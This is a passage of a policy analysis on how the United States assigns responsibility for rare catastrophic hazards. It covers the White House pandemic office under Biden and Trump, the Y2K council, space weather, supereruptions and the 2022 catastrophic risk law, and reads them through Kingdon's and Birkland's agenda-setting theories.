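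The episode did show how easily a White House post could disappear. Sekar notes that presidents had created such posts from time to time at their own discretion, and no statute had required them.

### What the 2022 statute gave the director

Congress changed this with the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a much larger spending bill. Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, wrote the Senate bill, which drew on 41 other bills and the ideas of 35 senators. One section of the act created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in the Executive Office of the President, the group of White House bodies that includes the NSC.

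The director of OPPR is the president's principal adviser on pandemics and sits on both the NSC and the Domestic Policy Council. The director's duties include clarifying each agency's role, measuring agencies' progress, leading work on the national biodefence strategy and chairing a regular working group of departments. When a serious outbreak begins, the director has ten days to appoint someone to deal with industry. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* sets out these duties and some tight limits on the director's power.

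| What the director can do | The limit |
|---|---|
| Give agency heads "strategic direction" | No power to overrule or penalize an agency that ignores it |
| Ask agencies for information | The statute authorizes agencies to provide it but does not require them to |
| Borrow staff from other agencies | The head of the agency must agree |
| Hire up to 25 employees | The statute provides no money to pay them |
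| Ensure that agencies apply the lessons of past outbreaks and exercises | Only "to the maximum extent feasible" |

A director with the president's backing could perhaps treat "strategic direction" as the power to command agencies. Without that backing, an agency head could refuse to follow the direction and face no penalty under the statute. Congress has given more leverage to the White House director of drug control policy, who reviews agencies' drug budgets each year and can certify them as inadequate. OPPR's director can only consult the president's budget office. On a web page that is now archived, the Biden White House said that OPPR "leads and coordinates actions" on biological threats, but under the statute the office's primary function is to advise and to support coordination.

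Congress also gave itself a way to check on the office. The director had to review the government's plans within a year, send two congressional committees a report on threats and gaps within 18 months, and send another every two years after that. But the Senate does not confirm the director. The Executive Office of the President also has no inspector general, so OPPR had no counterpart to the auditors who pressed NASA about its asteroid survey.

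OPPR therefore had a clearly stated duty and an official accountable for it, but little authority and no money of its own. Its survival depended on the next president.

### The office at work

Biden opened the office in the summer of 2023. It took over the work of the White House teams on Covid-19 and mpox, and Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force general, became its first director on 7 August, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*. In April 2024 Biden abolished the post of Covid-19 coordinator and gave its duties to OPPR's director. His order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, made one official responsible for more of the White House's work on disease but didn't increase that official's power over the departments.

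Friedrichs told Goodman that OPPR began without a budget, and that Congress later added money to the Executive Office's budget without reserving any for OPPR. He estimated that the office would need about $6.8 million to carry out all its duties. Congress never appropriated this amount because it was funding the government through temporary measures that mostly continued existing spending. OPPR relied on staff from other agencies, which agreed to keep paying them.

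Bird flu became the office's main test. After the virus appeared in dairy cattle, Friedrichs held daily calls with the Agriculture Department, the CDC, the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the health department's preparedness organization. The calls dropped to three a week and then to one by the end of Biden's term. He said they were valuable because everyone had the same facts and understood the reason for each decision. The staff also wrote a new guide to outbreaks, the Playbook for Biological Incident Response.

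Goodman also reports that OPPR spent $2.8 billion on bird flu, including compensation for dairy farmers and a programme for testing milk. The office had no budget, so the money almost certainly belonged to other agencies, and OPPR must have helped decide how they used it. That would be considerable influence for an office that could not give them orders.

A former leader of OPPR, writing in Think Global Health, also credits the office with leading the domestic response to mpox and Marburg virus disease, and with drawing up a government-wide map of spending on vaccines, drugs and tests, which helped shift research towards bird flu. The writer is assessing their own work, and it is hard to know how much the agencies would have done without the office. The map is the most persuasive example, since no single agency would have had reason to catalogue what all the others were buying.

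### How the office emptied

While campaigning in April 2024, Trump told *Time* magazine that he would probably disband OPPR, which he considered expensive and potentially wasteful because pandemics are hard to predict. The cost is a poor reason to disband it, because if the office needed $6.8 million a year, it would pay for itself by reducing the annual chance of another $16 trillion pandemic like Covid-19 by about 1 in 2.4 million. It is fairer to ask whether a coordinating office reduces the risk at all, and Trump's doubt about preparing for unpredictable events is at least relevant to that question.

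He did not try to abolish the office after he returned to power. On his first day, 20 January 2025, his order on the NSC gave OPPR's director a seat on the council, as the statute already required. But he did not appoint a director, and the staff left. The counts are fairly consistent, except on the size of the office at its peak. The count of 15 comes from *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a July 2026 report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

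| Date | People working at OPPR | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, under Biden | 15 | NOTUS |
| | About 20 | Goodman |
| | More than 20 | Think Global Health |
| 20 January 2025 | 6 | Think Global Health |
| Early 2025 | 1 | Goodman |
| End of June 2025 | None | Think Global Health |
| July 2026 | 1 | NOTUS |

The difference between 15 and 20 may come from who counted as staff, since so many were on loan. The loans also help explain why the office emptied so quickly. An employee on loan has a job to go back to, and the White House can let the arrangement lapse without dismissing anyone or asking Congress. The administration also removed OPPR's pages from the White House website.

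### Gerald Parker's job

Sources disagree about whether the office had a director in early 2025. Daily Intake, a blog, reported that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker, a veterinarian with long government experience, to lead OPPR, and NOTUS still described him that way in 2026. But Goodman gives his title as senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, which is an NSC post. The former OPPR leader writes in Think Global Health that Parker's appointment as the office's director never took effect.

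Parker almost certainly held only the NSC post, since Goodman and the former OPPR leader agree on his title. The confusion is understandable because the White House never formally announced his appointment, and its press office did not answer Goodman's questions about his role. His predecessor, Friedrichs, was both the NSC's senior director for global health security and biodefence and the head of OPPR, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Murray complained that Trump had moved OPPR into the NSC. That describes the practical effect reasonably well, but the law still placed the office outside the NSC.

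There is a case for handling pandemics from the NSC. Raj Panjabi, who ran its biodefence directorate under Biden, told Goodman that the council has a strong policymaking process and access to computer systems that OPPR staff lacked. He also thought it was good to have one person in one office. The drawback is that the public can request OPPR's records but not the NSC's.

The argument soon mattered much less in practice, because Parker's small team shrank and he resigned in July 2025, leaving both the NSC directorate and OPPR empty.

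### Who did the work instead

The White House says the work continued. A spokesperson told NOTUS in July 2026 that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions" with the agencies. According to News Times, the White House also pointed to its response to an Ebola outbreak in central Africa, which included aid, the evacuation of American citizens and travel restrictions.

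Authorities confirmed that outbreak, centred on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in May 2026. By July it had caused more than 2,000 cases and 750 deaths, according to KFF (2026), a health policy research organization. The State Department announced $270 million in direct funding. The White House later asked Congress for $1.4 billion more, and the NSC added a few staff to work on the outbreak, according to the Miller Center's *America knows how to defeat Ebola*.

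The White House has a good case on funding. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) finds that the United States funded this response at least as fast as earlier ones. It also finds that the closure of the foreign aid agency USAID and other changes since 2025 had altered how the response was organized, with unknown consequences.

Coordination is harder to measure, and most of the critics are former officials who may be inclined to value their old jobs. In May, Friedrichs told NOTUS that the cuts had left nobody in the White House who could lead a response to an outbreak. John Lowe, who helps run the network of American hospitals equipped for diseases like Ebola, is more independent. He said the agencies were talking to each other, but the talks seemed to lack structure and organization.

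A missed deadline provides firmer evidence. In 2025 Trump ordered a moratorium on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and gave the White House science office up to 180 days to issue new rules for scientists. More than a year later it had not issued them. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible at the NSC and the science office kept leaving. OPPR had helped finish such policies under Biden. The new administration wanted these rules, so indifference is unlikely to explain the delay, though their technical and contentious nature may also have contributed.

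OPPR had no staff for about a year. Think Global Health cites an expert estimate that a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 has more than a 1 in 4 chance of occurring within a decade. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of one beginning during that year was about 3%.

### A director for five months

In early July 2026 the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former FDA official, to lead OPPR. She came on loan from the health department, where she was senior counsellor to the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, returned to the NSC as its director of bioresponse. Some reports say OPPR had two staff in 2026, probably because they count Idowu.

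Former officials told NOTUS that both women were experienced and that the appointments might mean the White House wanted a larger role in handling outbreaks. But they thought two people were far too few. Besides Ebola, the country was dealing with a record measles outbreak, hantavirus on a cruise ship and a parasite in lettuce that had made thousands ill. One former official said a White House coordinator is mainly useful for breaking ties between agencies, which one person can do if the president supports her. Writing plans and following up on them takes more people.

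On 10 November, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as OPPR's director. The post of US coordinator for global health security was vacant, and the health department had a principal deputy, Sean Kaufman, but no assistant secretary for preparedness and response. In April, the White House had announced Kaufman as its choice for assistant secretary, according to *(More) Recent Shifts in HHS Leadership* (2026), a briefing from ASTHO, the association of state health officials.

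Then on 30 November the administration made Brenner acting head of the FDA, as CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* (2026) reports. An acting commissioner can normally serve for 210 days. The career summary in *Kennedy appoints 'MAHA mom' to top FDA post*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, lists her most recent post as Kennedy's counsellor and doesn't mention OPPR. In early December it was unclear whether she would stay on as the White House's pandemic coordinator. If she does, she will also be running one of the agencies she is supposed to coordinate.

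### What the statute could and could not secure

The statute did keep the office in existence. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, told Goodman that a president cannot dismantle an agency that Congress has created. Trump could therefore revive OPPR in July 2026 without a new law, and its director's duties and seats on the councils were already in place. The statute also let outsiders request the office's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which they could not have done with an NSC directorate. That month American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, requested OPPR's plans, its briefings and Brenner's messages about emerging diseases.

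But the statute assigns nearly every duty to the director and sets no deadline for the president to appoint one. While the post is vacant, nobody is responsible for those duties. OPPR's second biennial report to Congress was due on 29 June 2026, when the office had no director or staff to write it. There was also no director to appoint the industry contact if the Ebola outbreak called for one.

Courts are unlikely to fill that gap, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress has stronger tools, such as reserving money for OPPR, holding hearings on the vacancy, or refusing to fund something the president wants until he fills the position. But Congress never gave the office its own money, even under Biden, when the director was meeting Murray regularly.

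A statute also cannot determine what a director believes. The White House told NOTUS that it was correcting a "damaging Biden approach" of long lockdowns and vaccine mandates, and CIDRAP describes Brenner as a public sceptic of vaccines. Congress wrote the office's duties broadly enough for directors with opposite views to carry them out, so the law could keep the office in place while its policies changed.

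NASA's asteroid office has outlasted three changes of president without a statute of its own, while OPPR, which had a statute, lost all its staff within six months of its first change of president. This may be partly because asteroids are much less divisive than pandemics. But the health department's preparedness organization also deals with pandemics, and it is still working 20 years after the 2006 law, even without a confirmed head. Like the asteroid office, it belongs to a large agency with permanent staff and a regular budget, whereas OPPR depended on borrowed staff and the interest of each new president.

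## Other hazards that test the pattern

Asteroid impact and pandemics both ended up with a designated owner, so these two cases alone cannot show why some hazards get one and others do not. Anything they have in common, such as a long series of expert reports, might be just as common among hazards that nobody owns. Other American cases ended differently. A powerful office took charge of the Year 2000 computer fault for two years and then closed. Several agencies share responsibility for severe space weather, and nobody seems to be responsible for the global effects of a very large volcanic eruption. Congress has also tried to address catastrophic risks as a single class.

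### The Year 2000 computer fault

In the 1950s and 1960s, programmers saved scarce computer memory by recording years with two digits, so 1966 became 66. Banks, manufacturers and government agencies still ran such code in the 1990s. On 1 January 2000, many of their systems would read 00 as 1900 and might make errors or stop working. The Social Security Administration alone had more than 50 million lines of code to check.

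Unlike an asteroid strike, this hazard had a known date. President Clinton's term ran until January 2001, so he would still be in office when it arrived.

The government still started slowly. A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on the problem in April 1996, and GAO put it on its high-risk list in February 1997. That May, only 21% of the most important systems at the 24 major departments and agencies were ready for the new date, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

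On 4 February 1998, before the Year 2000 computer fault had caused any serious harm, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. His executive order, *Year 2000 Conversion* (White House, 1998), required the council's chair to oversee the agencies' repairs and, with the budget director, to report to the president at least every three months. Agency heads had to give the work their highest priority and, as far as the law allowed, supply the staff and information the chair asked for. OPPR's director, by contrast, can borrow staff only if the agency agrees.

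Clinton gave the job to John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen wrote that he might have been the only person willing to take it. He had told reporters at the start that it was "the greatest bag holder job in the world". If all went well, people would ask what the fuss had been about, and if it went badly, they would ask who was in charge. Hood expects officials to think mainly about avoiding blame, and an official who did would have turned the job down.

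The order gave Koskinen no power over private companies, so he had to persuade them. The council identified 25 areas outside the federal government where computer failures would cause serious trouble, including electricity, pharmaceuticals and water treatment. In each area, a federal agency worked with the national trade groups. Companies' lawyers warned them against sharing information about the fault, because cooperating with competitors might break antitrust law and giving out wrong information might lead to lawsuits. Koskinen asked Congress to limit these risks, and it passed a law to do so in October 1998. Persuasion had a good chance of working because a bank or power company that ignored the fault would suffer much of the damage itself.

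That same month, Congress set aside $3.35 billion in emergency funds for the repairs. The budget office estimated that federal spending would total $8.4 billion between 1996 and 2000 (Government Executive, *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000*, 1999). To monitor agencies' progress closely, congressional committees held more than 100 hearings in four years, and one House subcommittee issued report cards grading each agency. Auditors at the Defense Department wrote more than 200 reports on its progress.

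By December 1999, 99.9% of the most important federal systems were ready. The council deserves only part of the credit, because Congress, GAO and the budget office were all pressing agencies before it existed. In January 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration was severely behind, with no central programme and no schedule. It set up a strong programme office in response to GAO's recommendations and had made excellent progress by September 1999.

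In June 1999, the White House's *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) gave Koskinen an information centre. The centre monitored events around the clock from 30 December to 3 January. A few systems failed. The Defense Department could not process information from one of its intelligence satellite systems and took until 3 January to restore it fully. Equipment that warns of dangerous winds near airports stopped working at eight sites for about two hours.

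As Koskinen had predicted, many people concluded that the danger had never been real. GAO's account contains some evidence against this view. By mid-February 2000, contractors for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, most of them from doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their systems. Unrepaired computers did get the date wrong. But a rejected insurance claim is much less serious than a national blackout, so these errors are weak evidence of how bad things would have been without the repairs.

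The council stayed open to watch for problems on 29 February, a leap day that some computers might not recognize, and closed at the end of March, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). While it existed, it came close to meeting the first four conditions of ownership, at least within the federal government. The hazard was over before the council had to survive a change of president. An executive order was enough for a hazard with an end date, but it would be a poor choice for one that might arrive in any century.

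GAO wanted to keep some of the momentum for computer security and other long-running problems, and suggested that Congress create a chief information officer for the whole government. In December 2002 Congress created a similar post in the budget office. The post is a legacy of the council, but its holder oversees government technology in general and does not own a particular hazard as the council did.

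### Severe space weather

The United States divides responsibility for solar storms much as Britain does. The main law is the U.S. Congress' *PROSWIFT Act* (2020), which stresses that clear roles and accountability are critical to an effective response. It describes the roles as follows:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Coordinates all federal work on space weather |
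| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Monitors and forecasts for civilian users |
| Defense Department | Monitors and forecasts for the military |
| NASA | Studies the physics of the Sun and its effects on Earth |
| National Science Foundation | Supports research from the ground |
| Interior Department | Measures changes in the Earth's magnetic field and assesses the electric currents they could cause |
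| Federal Aviation Administration | Sets out what aviation needs from forecasts |

The White House science office therefore leads in that it must coordinate the others. The Act requires it to help the country prepare for space weather, limit the damage and recover. It does so partly through a working group of agencies, advised by up to 15 people from universities, space weather companies and the industries that use forecasts. The Act also required a strategy for observing space weather, an outside review of that strategy, and a plan for carrying it out, with a cost estimate. Requiring the estimate is an improvement on Britain's 2021 strategy, which did not cost its commitments.

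The Act does much less to protect what a storm would hit. When he signed it on 21 October 2020, Trump (2020) complained that it did not address the resilience of critical infrastructure, and that without this the country would remain vulnerable "regardless of how accurate forecasting becomes". His point is a good one, though other laws provide some protection. Power companies, for example, have to follow reliability rules made under electricity laws.

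Funding is probably not the main weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Space Weather* quotes an estimate that federal agencies devoted nearly $350 million to space weather in fiscal year 2019. That is more than two and a half times what NASA's asteroid office had in 2023. But the money is spread across several agencies, and the science office can't move it from forecasting to protection when it thinks protection matters more.

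In January 2026, the U.S. Congress' *Promoting Research and Observations of Space Weather*, an official compilation, still listed the law as never amended. If anyone has closed the gap that Trump described, they did so without amending the law.

Congress is still interested in space weather. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Weathering the Solar Storm* (2026) announced a hearing for 19 November on America's space weather capabilities. The two witnesses listed were the head of NASA's division for studying the Sun and the director of the National Weather Service. They could answer for the research and the forecasts, but neither runs the office that coordinates the whole effort or is responsible for the power grid.

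Responsibility for space weather is therefore fragmented, but it has a coordinator. The duties are clear and the funding is substantial. The arrangement has lasted through two changes of president, partly because most of the work belongs to large agencies that would forecast and study the Sun anyway. Authority is the weakest condition, as it is for the asteroid office. The fourth condition is only partly met, because Congress has to question several officials about different parts of the hazard.

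### Very large volcanic eruptions

A supereruption is an explosive eruption at the top of volcanologists' scale, far larger than anything modern humans have experienced. It would bury the surrounding region in ash and could put enough sulphur gas into the upper atmosphere to cool the climate, which would damage harvests in countries thousands of miles away.

If likelihood alone decided which hazards got an office, volcanoes would have had one before asteroids. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a 2024 RAND report for the Department of Homeland Security, puts the chance of a supereruption at about 1 in 15,000 a year, or about 1 in 3,700 during a four-year presidential term. Supereruptions are nearly seven times as frequent as strikes by asteroids 300 metres across, which could devastate a country, and more than 600 times as frequent as strikes by asteroids 3 km across, which could devastate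 the world.

The US Geological Survey, a science agency within the Interior Department, is responsible for part of this hazard. It monitors American volcanoes and warns of eruptions. But scientists know little about when and where supereruptions will happen and how they would affect the rest of the world, which RAND attributes to inadequate monitoring, gaps in the geological record, and uncertain models. An American agency would also have limited control over the monitoring of a volcano abroad, even though an eruption there could ruin American harvests.

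It is much harder to find an office responsible for an eruption's global effects on food and climate. One reason may be that nobody can stop an eruption. RAND found no credible way to make one less likely, and the ideas for limiting its effect on the climate include catching the erupted material with tents or robots in the stratosphere. NASA can at least try to push an asteroid off course, which makes its office's job more appealing.

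An agency responsible for eruptions could still prepare for them, even with no way to prevent them. RAND's suggestions include warnings, evacuations and new sources of supplies to keep people alive. The agency could also plan how to feed the country after a failed harvest, and much of that plan would be equally useful after a nuclear war, for which RAND suggests stockpiling food. This overlap is a reason to give one body responsibility for several catastrophes, and Congress took a step in that direction in 2022.

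### Catastrophic risks as a class

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, six days before the law that created OPPR. An earlier version, described in *Senate Report 117-254*, would have set up a committee of agencies to study the risks and write a response strategy. The final Act instead gives the work to the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, who must consult a long list of other officials.

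The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and threats from emerging technologies. The list does not name AI, but RAND's researchers examined AI as an emerging technology and covered engineered viruses in their chapter on pandemics.

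The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, but the department published it about ten months late. Pielke (2024) wrote in *Global Existential Risks* on 13 November 2024 that it had come out two weeks earlier. RAND did the work through a research centre it runs for the department. Its team searched databases of academic papers, government reports and private research, and summarized the findings on each hazard. The team used only unclassified material, which may have mattered most for nuclear war and biological weapons, because governments keep much of what they know about them secret.

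| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected change in risk over ten years | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once in 10 million years | Steady or falling | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
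| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Rising | Good on temperatures in the near term, weaker on later decades and tipping points |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Rising | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, but little on accidents or engineered viruses |
| Supereruption | Once in 15,000 years | Steady or falling | Clear that they happen, but limited on when, where and with what global effects |

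The Act had called for estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. RAND's summary says the total has been rising and will probably continue to rise, but gives no number. This is reasonable, because estimates for nuclear war alone run from almost nothing to more than 80%, and any total would depend mainly on which of them the researchers picked.

RAND expects the risk from two hazards to stay level or fall. Both are natural, and one of them, asteroid impact, has a responsible office. The risk is rising for hazards that people cause or make worse. RAND also found that AI could increase the danger from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, as well as being a danger itself.

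RAND was least certain about AI. It suggested ways to respond to and recover from catastrophes caused by the other hazards, but marked that category "not applicable" for AI because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. All its suggestions for AI were measures to take before a catastrophe, such as building safer systems, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release, and pausing development until safety rules exist. It also advised governments to write plans for a hazard once there is adequate evidence about it. An official could use that advice to put off planning for AI indefinitely, although RAND also recommended adapting plans to uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

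The plans the Act requires are a poor match for these suggestions. The Act requires the secretary to add a strategy for catastrophes to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans. The strategy must explain how the government would provide Americans with food, water, shelter and other basic needs. Planners must assume that the power, transport and communications networks may be down, that state and local governments are barely functioning, and that the armed forces can't help much. This would be useful preparation for a supereruption, though it covers only the American population and does little to address a world food shortage beyond calling for agreements with allies on relief. For AI, the strategy leaves out prevention, the focus of all RAND's suggestions.

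Judged by the five conditions, the Act creates a duty to assess catastrophic risks and plan for surviving them, but not to reduce them. It expressly gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and no money. The secretary answers to four congressional committees, but only has to send them a new assessment every ten years. The duty is in a statute, so it should survive a change of president. But the next assessment is not due until December 2033, which, although soon enough for volcanoes, is much too late for AI.

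The Act sets no deadline for adding the strategy to the emergency plans. Under the U.S. Code, FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of its completion, and the secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. RAND described its assessment as a foundation for these later steps, which suggests that they were still to come in 2024. It is unclear whether the department has taken them since. If it hasn't, it has missed no deadline, because each deadline depends on the strategy being finished, and the department can decide when to finish it.

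## Which causes produced the owners

The American cases suggest at least six reasons a government takes charge of a rare hazard, besides the popular explanation that something terrible has to happen first: a near miss or a dramatic event far away, experts who made the hazard measurable, a legislator who wrote a duty into law, a critical audit, an existing agency with the skills and the desire to take the job, and a low cost with no organized opposition.

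Several of these causes can apply to the same office. The American political scientists John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland developed theories that help explain how such causes combine.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) divides policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something the government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration and shifts in the public mood. The streams run largely independently, and change becomes possible when someone joins them during a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity.

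The theory grew out of the garbage can model, a 1972 account of organizations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes the model's description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", meaning that people often start with a favourite proposal and then find a problem to attach it to.

Most opportunities to change policy pass unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that specialists may need to have a proposal ready before politicians take an interest, because attention often moves elsewhere before anyone can design one.

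The asteroid office fits the theory well in how it was prepared, but less well in when it opened. NASA's advisers proposed its name and a design in October 2010, more than five years before the agency used them. The explosion over Chelyabinsk in February 2013 brought NASA's administrator before Congress within five weeks. The design was already available, yet NASA took nearly three more years to open the office, so a vivid event and a finished proposal were probably not enough on their own.

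Once an office exists, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political opportunity that came before it. A defender of Kingdon could therefore reply that the politics were not right until 2016, but the same reply would work for any date. Kingdon's theory is more useful as a list of what may be missing when nothing happens.

### What Birkland measured

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn why only some disasters become focusing events. In his model, which he sets out in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, how much attention a hazard gains depends on five things: news coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many people and groups start to speak about the issue, and their attitude to existing policy.

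Birkland found that more news coverage and more damage were associated with more attention to the problems a disaster revealed. But the politics of each policy area also made a substantial difference to what followed, according to *Thomas A. Birkland*, the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of his work. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill caused highly visible damage in Alaska and ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill cleanup laws. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less tangible effects and less concrete political results.

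Birkland also studied what witnesses discussed in congressional hearings. Witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief when the subject was a particular earthquake, and about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards when it was earthquakes in general. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief in both situations. His model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, and he thinks this is because there is more politics around earthquakes.

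A disaster alone therefore seems to draw attention mainly to its victims. Prevention receives attention when there is already a programme that people can defend or criticize in years without a disaster. This is a reason to doubt that a disaster alone will produce an owner. It is not conclusive, because Birkland's model explains how much attention a hazard receives, and Congress can discuss a hazard for years without making anyone responsible for it.

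### The claim that only a disaster creates an owner

The White House pandemic office best supports the popular explanation. The Washington Times (2023) quotes Patty Murray, who wrote the bill with Richard Burr, as saying Covid-19 had made it "painfully clear" the country was not ready. The Senate HELP Committee, which handles health legislation, had spent nearly a year reviewing the government's response. It is hard to believe that Congress would have created the office in 2022 without the pandemic.

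Some of the ideas, however, predated the pandemic. In *Prepared Statement of Ranking Member Richard Burr*, Burr (2022) told the committee that it was building on three decades of bipartisan work. In 2015, a privately funded panel had called for a leader above the departments, and Barack Obama's staff had already run a White House directorate for epidemics. BPC Action, the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, welcomed the office as a way to meet the think tank's recommendation that the government clarify federal roles in a pandemic. Covid-19 gave politicians a reason to adopt proposals that specialists already had, much as Kingdon would expect.

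Congress did not always wait for a pandemic before making an office responsible for preparing for one. It created the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness in December 2006, when the bird flu strain that had alarmed officials was still mainly a threat to poultry. This was not a calm period, though, because Hurricane Katrina had exposed serious failures in the federal response to emergencies the year before.

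The other cases are harder to reconcile with the claim. NASA's legal duty to survey asteroids dates from 2005 and the design of its office from 2010, both before Chelyabinsk. President Clinton set up his council on the Year 2000 computer fault almost two years before the damage was expected, prompted by a known deadline rather than a disaster.

The pandemic office followed a far worse disaster than Chelyabinsk, yet its director still cannot overrule an agency. This is also evidence against the argument that the asteroid office is too weak to count and that only a disaster produces an owner with real authority.

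### Comets and close passes

A scare might be enough to create a responsible office, even without a disaster. *US space policy and planetary defense*, a 2014 analysis in The Space Review, gives much of the credit for asteroid policy to Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, which hit Jupiter in July 1994. It concludes that without the comet, policy on detecting asteroids would probably have advanced far more slowly, if at all.

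The article's chronology suggests the comet played a smaller role. Congress was already pressing NASA about asteroids, and the House science committee had held a public hearing on them on 24 March 1993, almost 16 months before the collision. The comet did speed things up. Later in 1994 the House passed a bill requiring NASA to catalogue the largest asteroids and to submit a plan and budget by the following February. But the bill never reached the president, so the collision did not produce a legal duty.

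*How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, a set of slides from the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, sums up the record as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". The slides pair events with the decisions that followed them: a close pass in 1989 with the 1990 order for a study, the Jupiter comet with the House bill, the asteroid Apophis in 2004 with the survey law of 2005, and Chelyabinsk with a House bill of 2014.

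The line about policy is plausible but easy to overstate. Asteroids pass the Earth so often that almost any decision will come soon after one. The slides also list the return of Comet Swift-Tuttle in 1992 but show no policy beside it. Apophis cannot have started the campaign for the 2005 law, because advocates wrote to congressional leaders and NASA's scientists finished their study of a wider search in 2003, the year before Apophis was discovered. The asteroid may have won over a few more members of Congress to a proposal already before them.

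### Experts, legislators and auditors

The astronomers' main contribution was to estimate how many large asteroids there were. Congress could then ask NASA to find 90% of them, and auditors could check its progress. Officials preparing for the year 2000 could similarly measure the share of important computer systems that were ready. Pandemic preparedness has no equally simple measure, so it is harder to give an agency a precise duty or to prove that it has failed in that duty.

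But measurement takes a long time to produce political results. NASA held its first workshop on impacts in 1981, nine years before Congress first asked it for work on the subject. In *The First Line of Defense*, Melamed (2021) applies Kingdon's framework to asteroids and finds that the main nontechnical obstacle to a defence system is politicians' incentives, partly because the system would probably be finished only after its backers had left office.

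A determined legislator can overcome this for long enough to pass a law. Both designated owners had sponsors who worked across party lines: Murray and Burr for pandemics, and the Democrat George Brown and the Republican Dana Rohrabacher for asteroids. These sponsors could mostly secure only the duty, not the money to carry it out. For five years after the 2005 law, the asteroid search received roughly 0.02% of NASA's spending, less than employees at the agency's headquarters spent on travel (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*).

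Congress also struggled to make presidents choose an owner. American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission*, published in 2021, says five administrations failed to answer Congress's 2008 request for a recommendation on asteroids. This criticism is unfair on detection, since the White House gave NASA a lead role in it in 2010, but closer to the truth on deflection. *NAC Planetary Defense Task Force Makes Five Recommendations to NASA*, a news report from October 2010, says the White House put off deciding who would be in charge of deflection.

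Critical audits preceded all three offices that Washington created. GAO put the Year 2000 fault on its high-risk list a year before Clinton set up his council. It added the health department's leadership of emergencies to the list 11 months before Congress created the pandemic office. NASA's inspector general criticized the asteroid programme 16 months before the agency opened its office.

NASA OIG has since written that its report gave officials "the justification they needed" to establish the office. An auditor has an interest in its own influence, but this claim is fairly modest, since a justification is most useful to people who already want to act. The report also depended on the target that Congress had set in 2005. GAO can look more freely across the whole government, as it did before 2000, so an audit can draw attention to a problem that no single agency owns, though someone with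 power still has to act on it.

### A willing agency and few opponents

NASA had the skills to search for asteroids, and the staff of its existing programme wanted the job even when their superiors did not. They helped the NASA Advisory Council task force write a proposal that was not simply an attempt to expand NASA's role. The task force expected the White House to give NASA the lead, but wrote that some of its recommendations should apply to another agency if that agency was chosen instead.

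No existing agency ranked above the departments that handle pandemics, so Congress had to create a new office. NASA's ability and willingness to take on asteroids help explain why it got the job, but they do not explain why politicians decided that a hazard needed an owner.

Low cost helped both offices. Planetary defence took 0.26% of NASA's budget in fiscal year 2016, by Dreier's figures, and the pandemic office cost even less. Neither could regulate anyone, so no industry had much reason to fight them. The 2020 law on solar storms also gave industry little to oppose. It organized research and forecasts but left out the resilience of power grids, where new requirements could have imposed costs on companies.

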